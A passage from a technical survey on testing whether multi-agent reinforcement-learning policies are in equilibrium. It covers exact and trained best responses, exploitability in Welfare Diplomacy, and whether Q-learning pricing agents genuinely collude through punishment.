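| Partner's policy | γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 0.9 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.63 | 0 |
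| Grim trigger | 0.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.125 | 0.125 |

In the last row, permanent defection earns 0.4 less than cooperation, so a researcher who tests only that deviation would wrongly conclude that cooperation is stable. Alternating between defection and cooperation is profitable because γ is below 2/3, the minimum tit-for-tat needs to sustain cooperation.

The test must also use the discount factor for which the equilibrium is claimed. Over a long game without discounting, the same alternating policy averages only 2.5 against tit-for-tat. A researcher who trained agents at γ = 0.6 but compared undiscounted returns would therefore miss the profitable deviation.

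### Finding the best response exactly

Once the partner is frozen, dynamic programming can find the best deviation without anyone having to guess it. Against tit-for-tat, a deviator needs to know only what its partner will do next, which is whatever the deviator did last. Let V(C) be the largest discounted total it can earn when the partner is about to cooperate, and V(D) the largest when the partner is about to defect. Then

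V(C) = max(3 + γV(C), 5 + γV(D))

V(D) = max(0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D))

The first option in each line is to cooperate and the second is to defect. To solve the equations, we set both values to zero and apply the equations repeatedly. At γ = 0.6, V(C) and V(D) are 5 and 1 after one pass, 6 and 3 after two, and 6.8 and 3.6 after three. Garrido-Merchán gives the limits as 7.8125 and 4.6875. Multiplying 7.8125 by 1 − γ gives the average of 3.125 in the table. The best action is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and to cooperate when it is about to defect, which produces the alternation. Stopping after the second pass would give the wrong answer, because continued cooperation still looks better at that point (6 versus 5.6).

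Enumeration is another exact method for small games. If the partner's next action depends only on the last round, some best response also depends only on the last round. A deterministic policy of this kind specifies a first action and a reply to each of four outcomes, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies to try. Larger games have too many policies to enumerate. With eight actions and only 100 distinguishable situations, an agent has 8¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

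Researchers have extended exact methods to somewhat richer games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses linear programming to compute best responses in games with hidden information. For two-player games with simultaneous moves, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) turns each player's deviation into a single-agent decision problem whose value is the gain from deviating. Both methods need a complete model of the game, which is rarely practical for a gridworld with neural-network policies.

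### Are the threats worth carrying out?

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent may be deterred from deviating by a threatened punishment that its partner would be foolish to carry out. Subgame perfection is stricter and excludes such threats. *CoopEval* (2026) explains that it requires the players to be in Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including points that their own policies would never reach.

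Two grim-trigger players satisfy this condition when γ is at least 1/2. After a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, so cooperating would earn a player 0 instead of 1 in that round and would not change later rounds.

Two tit-for-tat players are not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the first player defects by mistake while the second cooperates. If the second player retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns defecting and the second player's discounted average payoff is 5/1.9 = 2.63. If the second player ignores the mistake, mutual cooperation resumes and that average is 3. The threat to retaliate deters defection, but carrying it out after a defection lowers the second player's average payoff by 0.37.

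It is enough to check deviations at single steps rather than every possible long deviation. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) shows why by splitting the gain from a long deviation into one contribution per step. Each contribution is what the agent would gain by departing from its policy at that step alone and then returning to it. If no single-step departure is profitable in any situation, no combination of them can be. For grim trigger, this leaves two situations to check, before and after the first defection.

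A test that starts from the beginning of an ordinary episode will not reveal an empty threat, because nothing triggers the punishment. A researcher can force one agent to defect for a few steps, return it to its fixed, trained policy, and look for the other agent's best response from that point. If the other agent would earn more by not retaliating, the policies fail the stricter condition, though they may still be a Nash equilibrium.

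### Training a deviator

When exact methods are infeasible, a researcher can replace one agent and train the replacement on its own reward while the other agents stay frozen. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for this training. The researcher then measures how much more reward the replacement earns than the original did.

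If the new agent earns more than the one it replaced, the original policies are not an equilibrium, apart from sampling error. A gain of zero proves much less, because the true gain is the maximum over all policies and training finds only one of them. The measured gain is therefore a lower bound. If the new agent earns less than the one it replaced, training has failed to match a policy that was already available, and the researcher should not report the shortfall as evidence of stability.

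In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the possible gain a trained deviator can miss in two-player zero-sum games. Their deviator combined a neural network with a search over future moves. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, it recovered 86 per cent of the exact NashConv of a random player. They also tested it on three weak policies with known exact values in a simplified version of two-player Texas Hold'em, and compared it with local best response, a shallow search guided by a hand-written poker rule.

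| Policy under test | Exact NashConv | Share found by trained deviator | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against a policy that the other method exploited almost fully. The researchers could not have known from either result alone that the search had fallen short. The exact answer is available as a check in these games, but usually not in a gridworld social dilemma.

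Testing an agent against a strong opponent can underestimate how much a deviator trained against it would gain. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player, which was not trying to exploit its opponent's particular mistakes, won 0.72 per game against one of Timbers and colleagues' learning agents. A deviator trained specifically against that agent won an average of 2.23 across the two seats.

The deviator's design can also make a researcher underestimate a gain. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.6, an agent with no memory cannot alternate between defecting and cooperating. It can only cooperate with a fixed probability, and the best one, 5/6, earns 3.017. The researcher would measure a gain of 0.017 when the true gain is 0.125. A deviator therefore needs at least enough memory to keep track of what its frozen partners remember.

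The result also depends on which reward the deviating agent is trained to maximize. An agent trained on a common reward may be unable to raise the group's total but still able to greatly increase its own reward by deviating. Willis and colleagues retrained all their agents with shared rewards and inferred from the total return that the agents had reached cooperative equilibria. This is evidence about the game with reward sharing, in which every agent was learning at once. To test the same policies in the original game, a researcher would freeze all but one and train that one on its individual reward.

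### Reporting the search

A failed search for a profitable deviation is evidence only if the search was thorough, so a report should describe it in as much detail as the original training. In its experiments with very large groups, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviators with different algorithms and reports the largest gain, which it calls "estimated exploitability" and describes as a lower bound. The two weaker deviators reached at least 94 per cent of the strongest one's value in every environment, and the last 50 of 200 training iterations changed the results by less than 1 per cent. Agreement between the three learners is reassuring, but all of them may miss the same deviation if it requires a long sequence of unrewarding steps.

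Reporting the largest of several noisy gains tends to overstate the gain from deviating. Suppose no profitable deviation exists, but a researcher trains 20 deviators that perform only as well as the original agent on average, and measures each one's gain with a standard error of 1 point. The largest measured gain will average about 1.9 points. Choosing the best deviator on one set of episodes and measuring its gain on another avoids this error.

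Researchers can also check whether the deviator can find a gain where one is known to exist. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in their Coin Game experiment by pairing the selfish learner with an unconditional cooperator. The learner was able to exploit the cooperator, so its cooperation with the tit-for-tat agent was not due to a general inability to learn the game.

The effort needed to find a profitable deviation is also informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so the two are equally exploitable, but a learner needs far more training to beat the first. A plot of the deviator's gain against its training time would show this difference. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a related measurement for an agent that plays three-player Liar's Poker. Deviators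 trained against an early version of the agent earned about 1.0 per round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25, so the later versions were at least harder to exploit with that training method.

An upper bound on the gain from deviating would be more convincing than a failed search, and researchers can calculate one for some games that are not zero-sum. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) tests a grid of alternative bids on sampled auctions, then adds allowances for sampling error and for better bids that may lie between the grid points. With high probability, no bidder can gain more than the resulting bound. The guarantee requires limits on how often a small change in a bid causes a jump in payoff. The method is practical for auctions because bids are easy to place on a grid, unlike policies for a 1,000-step episode in a gridworld.

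### Welfare and exploitability in Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tests for both parts of a cooperative equilibrium, high welfare and no profitable deviations. It adapts Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which countries use military units to capture territories called supply centres. In the original game, only one player can win outright. In the adapted version, each player receives points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and tries to finish with as many points as possible. Disbanding units therefore earns points but leaves a country open to attack.

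The researchers proved that a simplified version with at least six players has cooperative equilibria. Each player captures one neutral centre, all disband their units in an agreed year, and everyone seizes the centres of any player that breaks the agreement. This is an equilibrium for every agreed year except the one two years before the last. If the players disband then, a cheat has time to capture undefended centres, but the others have no time to retaliate. Disbanding earlier earns the players more but requires them to coordinate a punishment.

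Mukobi and colleagues tested language models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, on the full game. Copies of one model played all seven countries for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Welfare was measured as the geometric mean of the players' points per year. The best possible score is about 4.84, which requires every country to capture five centres, except Italy, which captures four, and then disband all its units. GPT-4 scored highest, and both it and Claude 2.0 outscored players that chose moves at random. Many of the other models did no better than random, so the paper's summary that its agents "attain high social welfare" is too generous.

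To measure exploitability, the researchers replaced one or two players with exploiters. They first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than a policy trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy. Their final exploiter combined the two:

- It starts by playing as the GPT-4 agent, which negotiates peace and disarms.
- Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to the trained policy and attacks.
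- When an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it returns to the GPT-4 agent, disbands its units and collects points.

A single exploiter could gain by deviating. In the games the researchers examined, the language models kept disarming and attributing peaceful motives to their neighbours, even while those neighbours were clearly attacking. A test that used only prompted exploiters would have made the agents look more stable than they were.

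The size of the gain is much less certain than its existence. The researchers played five ordinary games for each model but only one for each choice of exploiters. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty, because the intervals include variation between ordinary games but not between exploited ones. For single exploiters, the reported score is the largest gain among five countries, each measured in one exploited game, so part of it may be luck. However, a deviator trained on Welfare Diplomacy might have gained more, because the exploiter followed a fixed plan that nobody had optimized for the new rules.

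### Deviations by several agents

Even if no agent can gain by deviating alone, a group may gain by deviating together. Suppose three agents earn 3 each by cooperating. If one defects, the other two punish it and it earns 2. If two defect, the third can't stop them, so they earn 4 each and the third earns 0. NashConv is zero when all three cooperate, even though any two of them would gain by defecting together.

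In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can change its policies in a way that benefits all its members. Such an equilibrium often doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues show that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none, because a player who cooperates can gain by defecting, and if both players defect, both gain by switching to cooperation together. They propose measuring the largest average gain that any coalition can achieve by deviating, and looking for policies that minimize it.

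When two agents deviate together, the result depends on how their gains are combined. If they gain 6 and 1, the average is 3.5 but the minimum is 1. Mukobi and colleagues used the minimum and measured lower exploitability with two exploiters than with one, although the pair conquered more of the map. The lower score does not show that the agents resisted coalitions better, because the exploiters had to share their conquests and the researchers had not designed them to work together.

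Testing every coalition is also difficult because each would need its own search, and seven agents can form 127 coalitions, including 21 pairs. Mukobi and colleagues tested five pairs, chosen so that the two exploiters were not neighbours.

### Stable policies with low welfare

When a thorough search finds no profitable deviation, the agents may still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a one-shot donation game, in which each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each player's preferred action is a best response to the other's, and learning returns to it after small disturbances. The agents' policies would therefore pass a stability test and appear settled in the training curves, but neither agent would receive a benefit.

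For this reason, Liu and colleagues combine the two measures in an exploitability–welfare frontier, which gives the highest total welfare the players can reach when no single player can gain more than a stated amount by deviating. The table shows this trade-off in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Besides the two familiar outcomes, it includes one in which a coin toss decides who defects and who cooperates. A player who deviates must choose an action before the toss.

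| Arrangement | Total payoff | Largest gain for one player | Average gain for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 2 | 0 |

If we allow no gain from deviating, the best total payoff is 2. Allowing a gain of 0.5 raises it to 5, and reaching the maximum of 6 requires allowing a gain of 2. The coin toss also has the smallest incentive to deviate if the two players can deviate together as well as alone, although one player exploits the other every time. In the repeated game, grim trigger sustains the maximum total with no gain from deviating if the players are patient enough.

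## Does retaliation show that cooperation is enforced?

A search may find no profitable deviation because the other agents would retaliate. Researchers can test for retaliation by forcing one agent to defect and watching how the others respond. Economists have studied this test most closely in simulated markets, where learning agents often settle on prices well above the competitive level. This is cooperation among sellers at the expense of buyers, which economists call collusion. The agents respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, but this is weak evidence that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

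### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, both sellers choose a price at the same time. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. A lower price therefore attracts some of the rival's customers and some people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

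If the sellers meet only once, the equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits per period:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

With only these two prices, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. But the agents can choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so they can also undercut by smaller amounts. The best reply to a rival at 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 0.41. Because the game repeats indefinitely, punishment could make such a cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.95, and grim trigger would sustain the monopoly price at any γ above about 0.4.

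The agents use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of estimates. The rows are the situations it can distinguish, which here are the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous period, and the columns are the 15 prices it can charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimates the discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the agent changes only the entry it has just used:

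new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest entry in the new situation)

An agent normally charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random. In the main experiment, the probability of exploring after t periods is e^(−0.000004t), which is 0.67 after 100,000 periods and 0.02 after a million. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

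Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the sellers' average profit, rescaled so that the competitive profit is 0 and the monopoly profit is 1. Over 1,000 training sessions, this profit gain averaged 0.85. Other researchers rescale prices instead:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The two scales give different numbers for the same behaviour. If both sellers charge 1.775, the collusion index is 0.67 but the profit gain is 0.86, because profit changes little near its maximum. On either scale, a high score is good only for the sellers, since buyers' losses aren't counted in any agent's return.

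### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the agents would punish a price cut by using an impulse-response test, in which a researcher disturbs a settled system once and records what follows. They froze both agents' policies, let prices settle, and then forced one agent for one period to charge its best reply to the rival's last price. The rival followed its own policy throughout, and the deviating agent returned to its policy in the next period.

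The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example from a settled price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back to where they had been, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the deviator lost more during this price war than it had gained from the cut. The researchers also tried every other size of cut, and almost all were unprofitable. They concluded that the agents had learned to punish defections for a while and then return to cooperation.

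### Genuine and spurious collusion

High prices can also persist because the agents have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, in which a scheme of reward and punishment keeps prices high.

They produced high prices of both kinds in a simpler market, where two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 1, to buyers who will pay up to 2. Agents without memory can't retaliate, so competition should bring the price down almost to cost. When these agents explored at random, prices almost always reached about 1.07, the lowest available level above cost.

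Prices stayed much higher when the agents explored through optimistic initialization, where every estimate in the table starts too high. Each time an agent tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so the estimate drops and another price becomes the most attractive. The switching stops once the estimates match the profits the agent is earning, which can happen while both sellers are still charging a high price. These agents charged high prices even when they had a memory but γ was so close to 0 that future punishment hardly counted.

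By contrast, when the algorithms explored randomly and had a memory, prices were high only when γ was high, and forced price cuts led to punishment. This pattern supports the view that the collusion was genuine, because punishment requires both memory and patience. In the 2020 experiments, the profit gain similarly fell to 0.16 at γ = 0.35. However, changing γ also changes how quickly Q-learning replaces old information. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is why the profit gain rose slightly again at even lower γ, where theory predicts no collusion.

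They also point out that in the period after a small price cut, both agents charged even less than the deviator had charged during the cut. They argue that a punishment would produce this overshoot, whereas a system merely drifting back to its resting point should not. This rules out a smooth drift, but prices set from a lookup table need not move smoothly. The agents learn each table entry separately, so prices can fall before they rise without the fall being a punishment.

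Some experiments and proofs support the spurious reading because they show agents cooperating without any ability to punish. Banchio and Mantegazza found that agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma can alternate between cooperation and defection, although they should learn to defect. Calvano and colleagues explain that each agent updates one estimate at a time, and the estimate for defection changes faster than the one for cooperation. The two estimates can then stay almost equal, so the agent keeps switching between the actions. This requires limited exploration, and agents that explore more learn to defect. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) considers two players who each choose how much their memoryless algorithm explores, and proves that both earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium of that choice.

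Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that agents with a one-period memory can also get stuck at a high price. Suppose every table entry starts at zero and, by chance, both agents charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The entries for that price become positive, while those for undercutting stay at zero because neither agent has tried it. Once exploration ends, both agents charge the high price forever. This outcome has positive probability, though the proof gives only a lower bound, based on that one sequence of events. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the price the agents settle on can depend on chance. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that produce grim trigger, which can be a genuine equilibrium. Knowing which algorithm a pair of agents uses is therefore not enough to tell whether they punish deviations.

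### The most profitable deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, each trained for two million periods, and ran several tests on the frozen policies. The pairs settled at an average collusion index of 0.668. In the forced-cut test, as before, the rival usually lowered its price (1,013 pairs), and both agents usually returned later to the price or cycle of prices they had started from (1,006 pairs). The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 per cent). On average, it produced an immediate gain of 0.035 followed by discounted losses of 0.208.

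This test tries only one kind of deviation, in which an agent cuts its price once and then resumes its old policy. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues had already shown that policies can produce the same pattern without being an equilibrium or a punishment scheme. Den Boer and colleagues concluded that a systematic test must check every deviation, and they ran such a test for a market with two prices.

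With 15 prices there are too many policies to list, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used dynamic programming to find the best response for each of the 2,048 agents. Switching to this response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

An agent that earns 0.32 per period would earn about 0.38 with a gain of this size, more than the 0.34 it would earn if both sellers charged the monopoly price. A seller can earn that much only by undercutting its rival in at least some periods. The best response therefore includes undercutting, which remains profitable despite the rival's retaliation.

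The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the forced-cut test can miss such a gain. Suppose γ = 0.6, one agent plays grim trigger and its partner plays tit-for-tat. If we force the grim-trigger agent to defect once and then return it to its policy, it keeps defecting forever, and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.6. It would have averaged 3.08 by defecting once and cooperating afterwards, and 3.125 by alternating between defection and cooperation. The loss in the test came from the agent's own continued defection, since tit-for-tat would have resumed cooperating after the agent did. In the pricing experiments too, part of the deviator's loss may come from its own later prices, because its policy also keeps the price low just after the forced cut.

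Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed gains to fading exploration. As agents explore less, they keep returning to a few situations, so most of the estimates in the table are based on very little experience. They suggest that the pairs have reached a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's estimates are correct for the situations that occur in play but may be wrong for others. They also trained agents on finer price grids for the same number of periods, which spreads the experience over more situations. The average index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This fits their explanation, but a larger table would also make a genuine punishment scheme harder to learn.

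### What sets off the price war?

If the rival cuts its price to punish undercutting, it should not do so after a price rise, which brings the rival more customers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by forcing one agent to charge the monopoly price for one period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price. The average price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51, then recovered as it had after a forced price cut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response in the same environment.

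This control rules out that the agents learned to retaliate specifically against undercutting, but they may still enforce an agreed price by punishing any departure from it. Calvano and colleagues make this point in reply to Epivent and Lambin, noting that grim-trigger strategies also punish price rises. They find it puzzling, however, that agents would learn to do so by trial and error. In the abstract of a conference talk, Lambin attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning and calls the apparent punishment schemes spurious.

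Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the agents respond to an opponent that does punish. They paired each agent with a scripted grim-trigger seller, which charged a cooperative price until the agent undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut the seller, and none of these went back to cooperating. Against nine scripted opponents, including this one, the average index was only 0.155. It ranged from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

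The agents evidently have no general rule for cooperating with a seller that punishes defection. This doesn't show what sustains prices between an agent and its own partner, because the scripted seller may have put the agent in a situation it rarely met in training. An agent that had settled at a different price might respond to the scripted seller's price as it would to any unfamiliar price.

The agents might also have failed to learn punishment because their tables were too small to represent it. To rule this out, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-coded two punishment rules in a table of the same size. One charged the competitive price while the rival undercut and then returned to the cooperative price. The other punished forever, using its own last price to track whether punishment had begun. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods.

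### Would prices have returned anyway?

Prices may return to a high level after a price war simply because of how the game works, even though the return looks like forgiveness. Two frozen agents with a one-period memory always move from a given pair of prices to the same next pair. Since there are only 225 pairs, prices must eventually either stay constant or repeat in a cycle. Such a constant pair or cycle is called an attractor.

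In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, or 89 per cent, prices reached the same attractor from every possible starting point. In these pairs, prices must therefore return to that attractor whether they are cut, raised or disturbed at random. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result in their own experiment, where 92 per cent of sessions returned to their long-run prices from any starting point, but they took it as evidence that the agents systematically resume cooperation.

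Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a null model to check what the test would find if the agents had learned nothing. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers from the same range and repeated the test.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

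Random agents returned to their earlier prices in most trials, so a return alone is not evidence of learning, let alone forgiveness. Trained agents did return faster and more reliably, and more often to a high price. Researchers who attribute part of the pattern to learning should therefore report the difference from the null model.

Agents with a single attractor can still enforce cooperation. Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are an example. If one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. They also return to cooperation from any other starting point, so they have only one attractor. With γ = 0.9 and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator lowered from 5 to 4, neither agent can gain by deviating in any situation, so cooperation is enforced. When there is only one attractor, therefore, determining whether cooperation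 is enforced requires calculating the best response, because the return to cooperation isn't enough to show it either way.

### Agents with new partners

An agent's rule for enforcing high prices might work only with its training partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched frozen agents from different training runs, the average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The re-matched agents' responses to other prices no longer led them back to a high one. Disagreement over how much to charge did not cause the drop, because the index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price.

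According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a similar collapse with a grid of 20 prices. They also found that collusion carried over to new partners when each agent could observe only its own last price. A frozen agent of this kind can't respond to a rival's price cut, so retaliation can't explain why these high prices survived.

Re-matching rules out the claim that each agent learned a strategy that would keep prices high with any similarly trained agent. It doesn't show that the original pairs were out of equilibrium, since two policies can be best responses to each other and still fail to keep prices high with any other agent.

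### How close are the agents to equilibrium?

Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both agents played best responses in the situations that occurred in normal play. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of its possible payoff in those situations. These figures seem hard to reconcile with an average gain of 17.5 per cent from deviating.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the two papers measured different gains. As they read the procedure, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by changing a single price and then following its own policy again. Calvano and colleagues call their result a best response, which suggests a full search over policies. But they also say they solved a system of linear equations. The equations would be linear only if the agent's later choices were fixed, because choosing the best later prices makes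 them nonlinear. This supports Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's reading, though the description is ambiguous.

Small gains from single price changes can add up to a large gain from a longer plan. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 per cent over all situations, including those that normal play never reaches. At γ = 0.95, the discount weights of all periods add up to 20, so a plan that leads through situations where each price change gains 0.9 per cent of the total discounted profit would gain about 18 per cent overall. If the 1.8 per cent refers to single changes, a longer plan could still gain 18 per cent.

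Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) note in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* that one-period deviations are enough to test for subgame perfection only if researchers try them in every situation. The impulse-response test covers only deviations from settled prices. Calvano and colleagues found that their agents' policies were very rarely subgame perfect.

Differences in training may also explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their agents for a fixed number of periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs without interruption until their policies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs in this stricter way, the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4 per cent. In all five pairs, the rival retaliated and the one-period cut was unprofitable.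 Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the results suggest that longer training reduces the incentive to deviate without removing it.

These results come from a single market model with a discount factor of 0.95 and agents that use lookup tables and remember one period. Agents with longer memories could more easily distinguish a first defection from an ongoing punishment, and agents with neural networks could apply what they learn at one price to similar prices. Either kind of agent might learn punishment schemes that the tested agents did not.

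### Sellers with neural networks

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested neural networks in the same market using soft actor-critic. This algorithm trains one network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 0.3, compared with 0.85 for the Q-learning agents. In 36 per cent of the tests on these agents, a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable. Frick describes the policies in these cases as mutual best responses and reports that all of them show punishment followed by a return to higher prices.

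Frick includes only cases in which the price cut is unprofitable overall, which nearly guarantees that the rival punishes the cut in all of them. A seller that switches to its best reply earns more in that period, so it can lose overall only if its later profits fall. If the rival doesn't respond, the cut will usually be profitable. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents learn to punish.

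A price cut can be unprofitable for reasons other than punishment. After 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, cuts were unprofitable in 41 per cent of tests, a higher share than at the end of training. Near the competitive price, a seller has little to gain from cutting even if no rival punishes the cut.

When cuts were profitable, they typically raised profit by a few hundredths of a per cent or less. But Frick averaged each gain over 100 periods, which makes the gain from even an unpunished cut look small. A cut that raises profit by 20 per cent for one period and has no later effect counts as a gain of 0.2 per cent. A seller that could repeat the cut would gain much more.

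Frick also checked some other deviations. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable when held for one period, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when held for five. No other one-period price in the tested range did better on average than the original cut. These checks strengthen the evidence, but the main results don't include a full search for the best response.

In one of Frick's runs, the pair responded more selectively than a typical Q-learning pair. Prices returned to their earlier high level after a small deviation but settled near the competitive price after a large one. A trained deviator could show whether the threat of a permanent price war makes all undercutting unprofitable.

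### Forced defection in other games

In a gridworld, researchers need to force harmless or helpful departures from an agent's usual behaviour as well as defections. Suppose agents in Commons Harvest fire their beams after researchers force one of them to pick the last apple in a patch. The researchers should also force that agent to leave apples it would normally take. If the others fire just as often, they are probably responding to unusual behaviour in general, though they might still be enforcing a fixed pattern of harvesting.

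The null model also has to suit the environment. In Commons Harvest, apples can grow back after a brief disturbance even if the agents' policies don't change, so a recovery in the harvest doesn't show that the agents have resumed cooperating. Random neural networks are a poor comparison because they may hardly collect any apples. A better comparison would be agents with similar harvesting skills that can't observe what the others do, because no recovery in their harvest could depend on recognizing a defection.

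Sivachandran and Paleja look for punishment by comparing how an agent acts after a rival cooperates with how it acts after the rival defects. They prove that in two-player games, an equilibrium sustained by punishment requires these actions to differ by at least a certain amount. An agent whose actions don't differ is therefore not punishing, but a difference doesn't prove that punishment makes defection unprofitable. They treat the claim that colluding Q-learners punish defection as a modelling assumption. Penalizing agents during training for responding differently to cooperation and defection substantially reduced collusion, but the penalty may also have disrupted learning in other ways.

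What a test measures depends on whether the agents keep learning during it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues gave their pricing agents new partners and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The recovery reflects what the agents learned with their new partners. Freezing their policies makes the test measure what they had learned before it began.

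Freezing the policies can also hide a form of enforcement. An agent without memory can't retaliate once its policy is frozen, but while it is still learning, repeated defection lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating until it defects too. Conjeaud argues that this reaction lets memoryless Q-learners sustain some cooperation. Researchers can test for it by forcing one agent to defect many times in a row while its partner is learning, then repeating the defections with the partner's learning turned off. If the partner stops cooperating only when it can learn, the retaliation comes from its learning rule, and a best response to its frozen policy will overstate what a persistent defector would gain.

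## How is exploitation between agents measured?

An agent's gain from deviating does not measure how much its partner loses. A defection that gains the defector almost nothing can greatly reduce the other player's payoff, so two policies can be close to equilibrium and still leave one agent vulnerable to a large loss.

### Gain, loss and gap

Researchers use "exploitation" for three quantities: how much an agent gains by taking advantage of its partner, how much the partner loses, and how unequal their payoffs become. The table gives all three for a single round. The first three games have the same payoffs as earlier. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

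| Game | Deviation | Deviator's gain | Partner's loss | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect against a cooperator | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chicken | Defect against a cooperator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | Defect against a cooperator | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Matching pennies | Predict the partner's choice instead of guessing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gain must equal the loss only in matching pennies, which is a zero-sum game. In the other three games, defecting also changes the total payoff, and in the Stag Hunt it leaves both players worse off.

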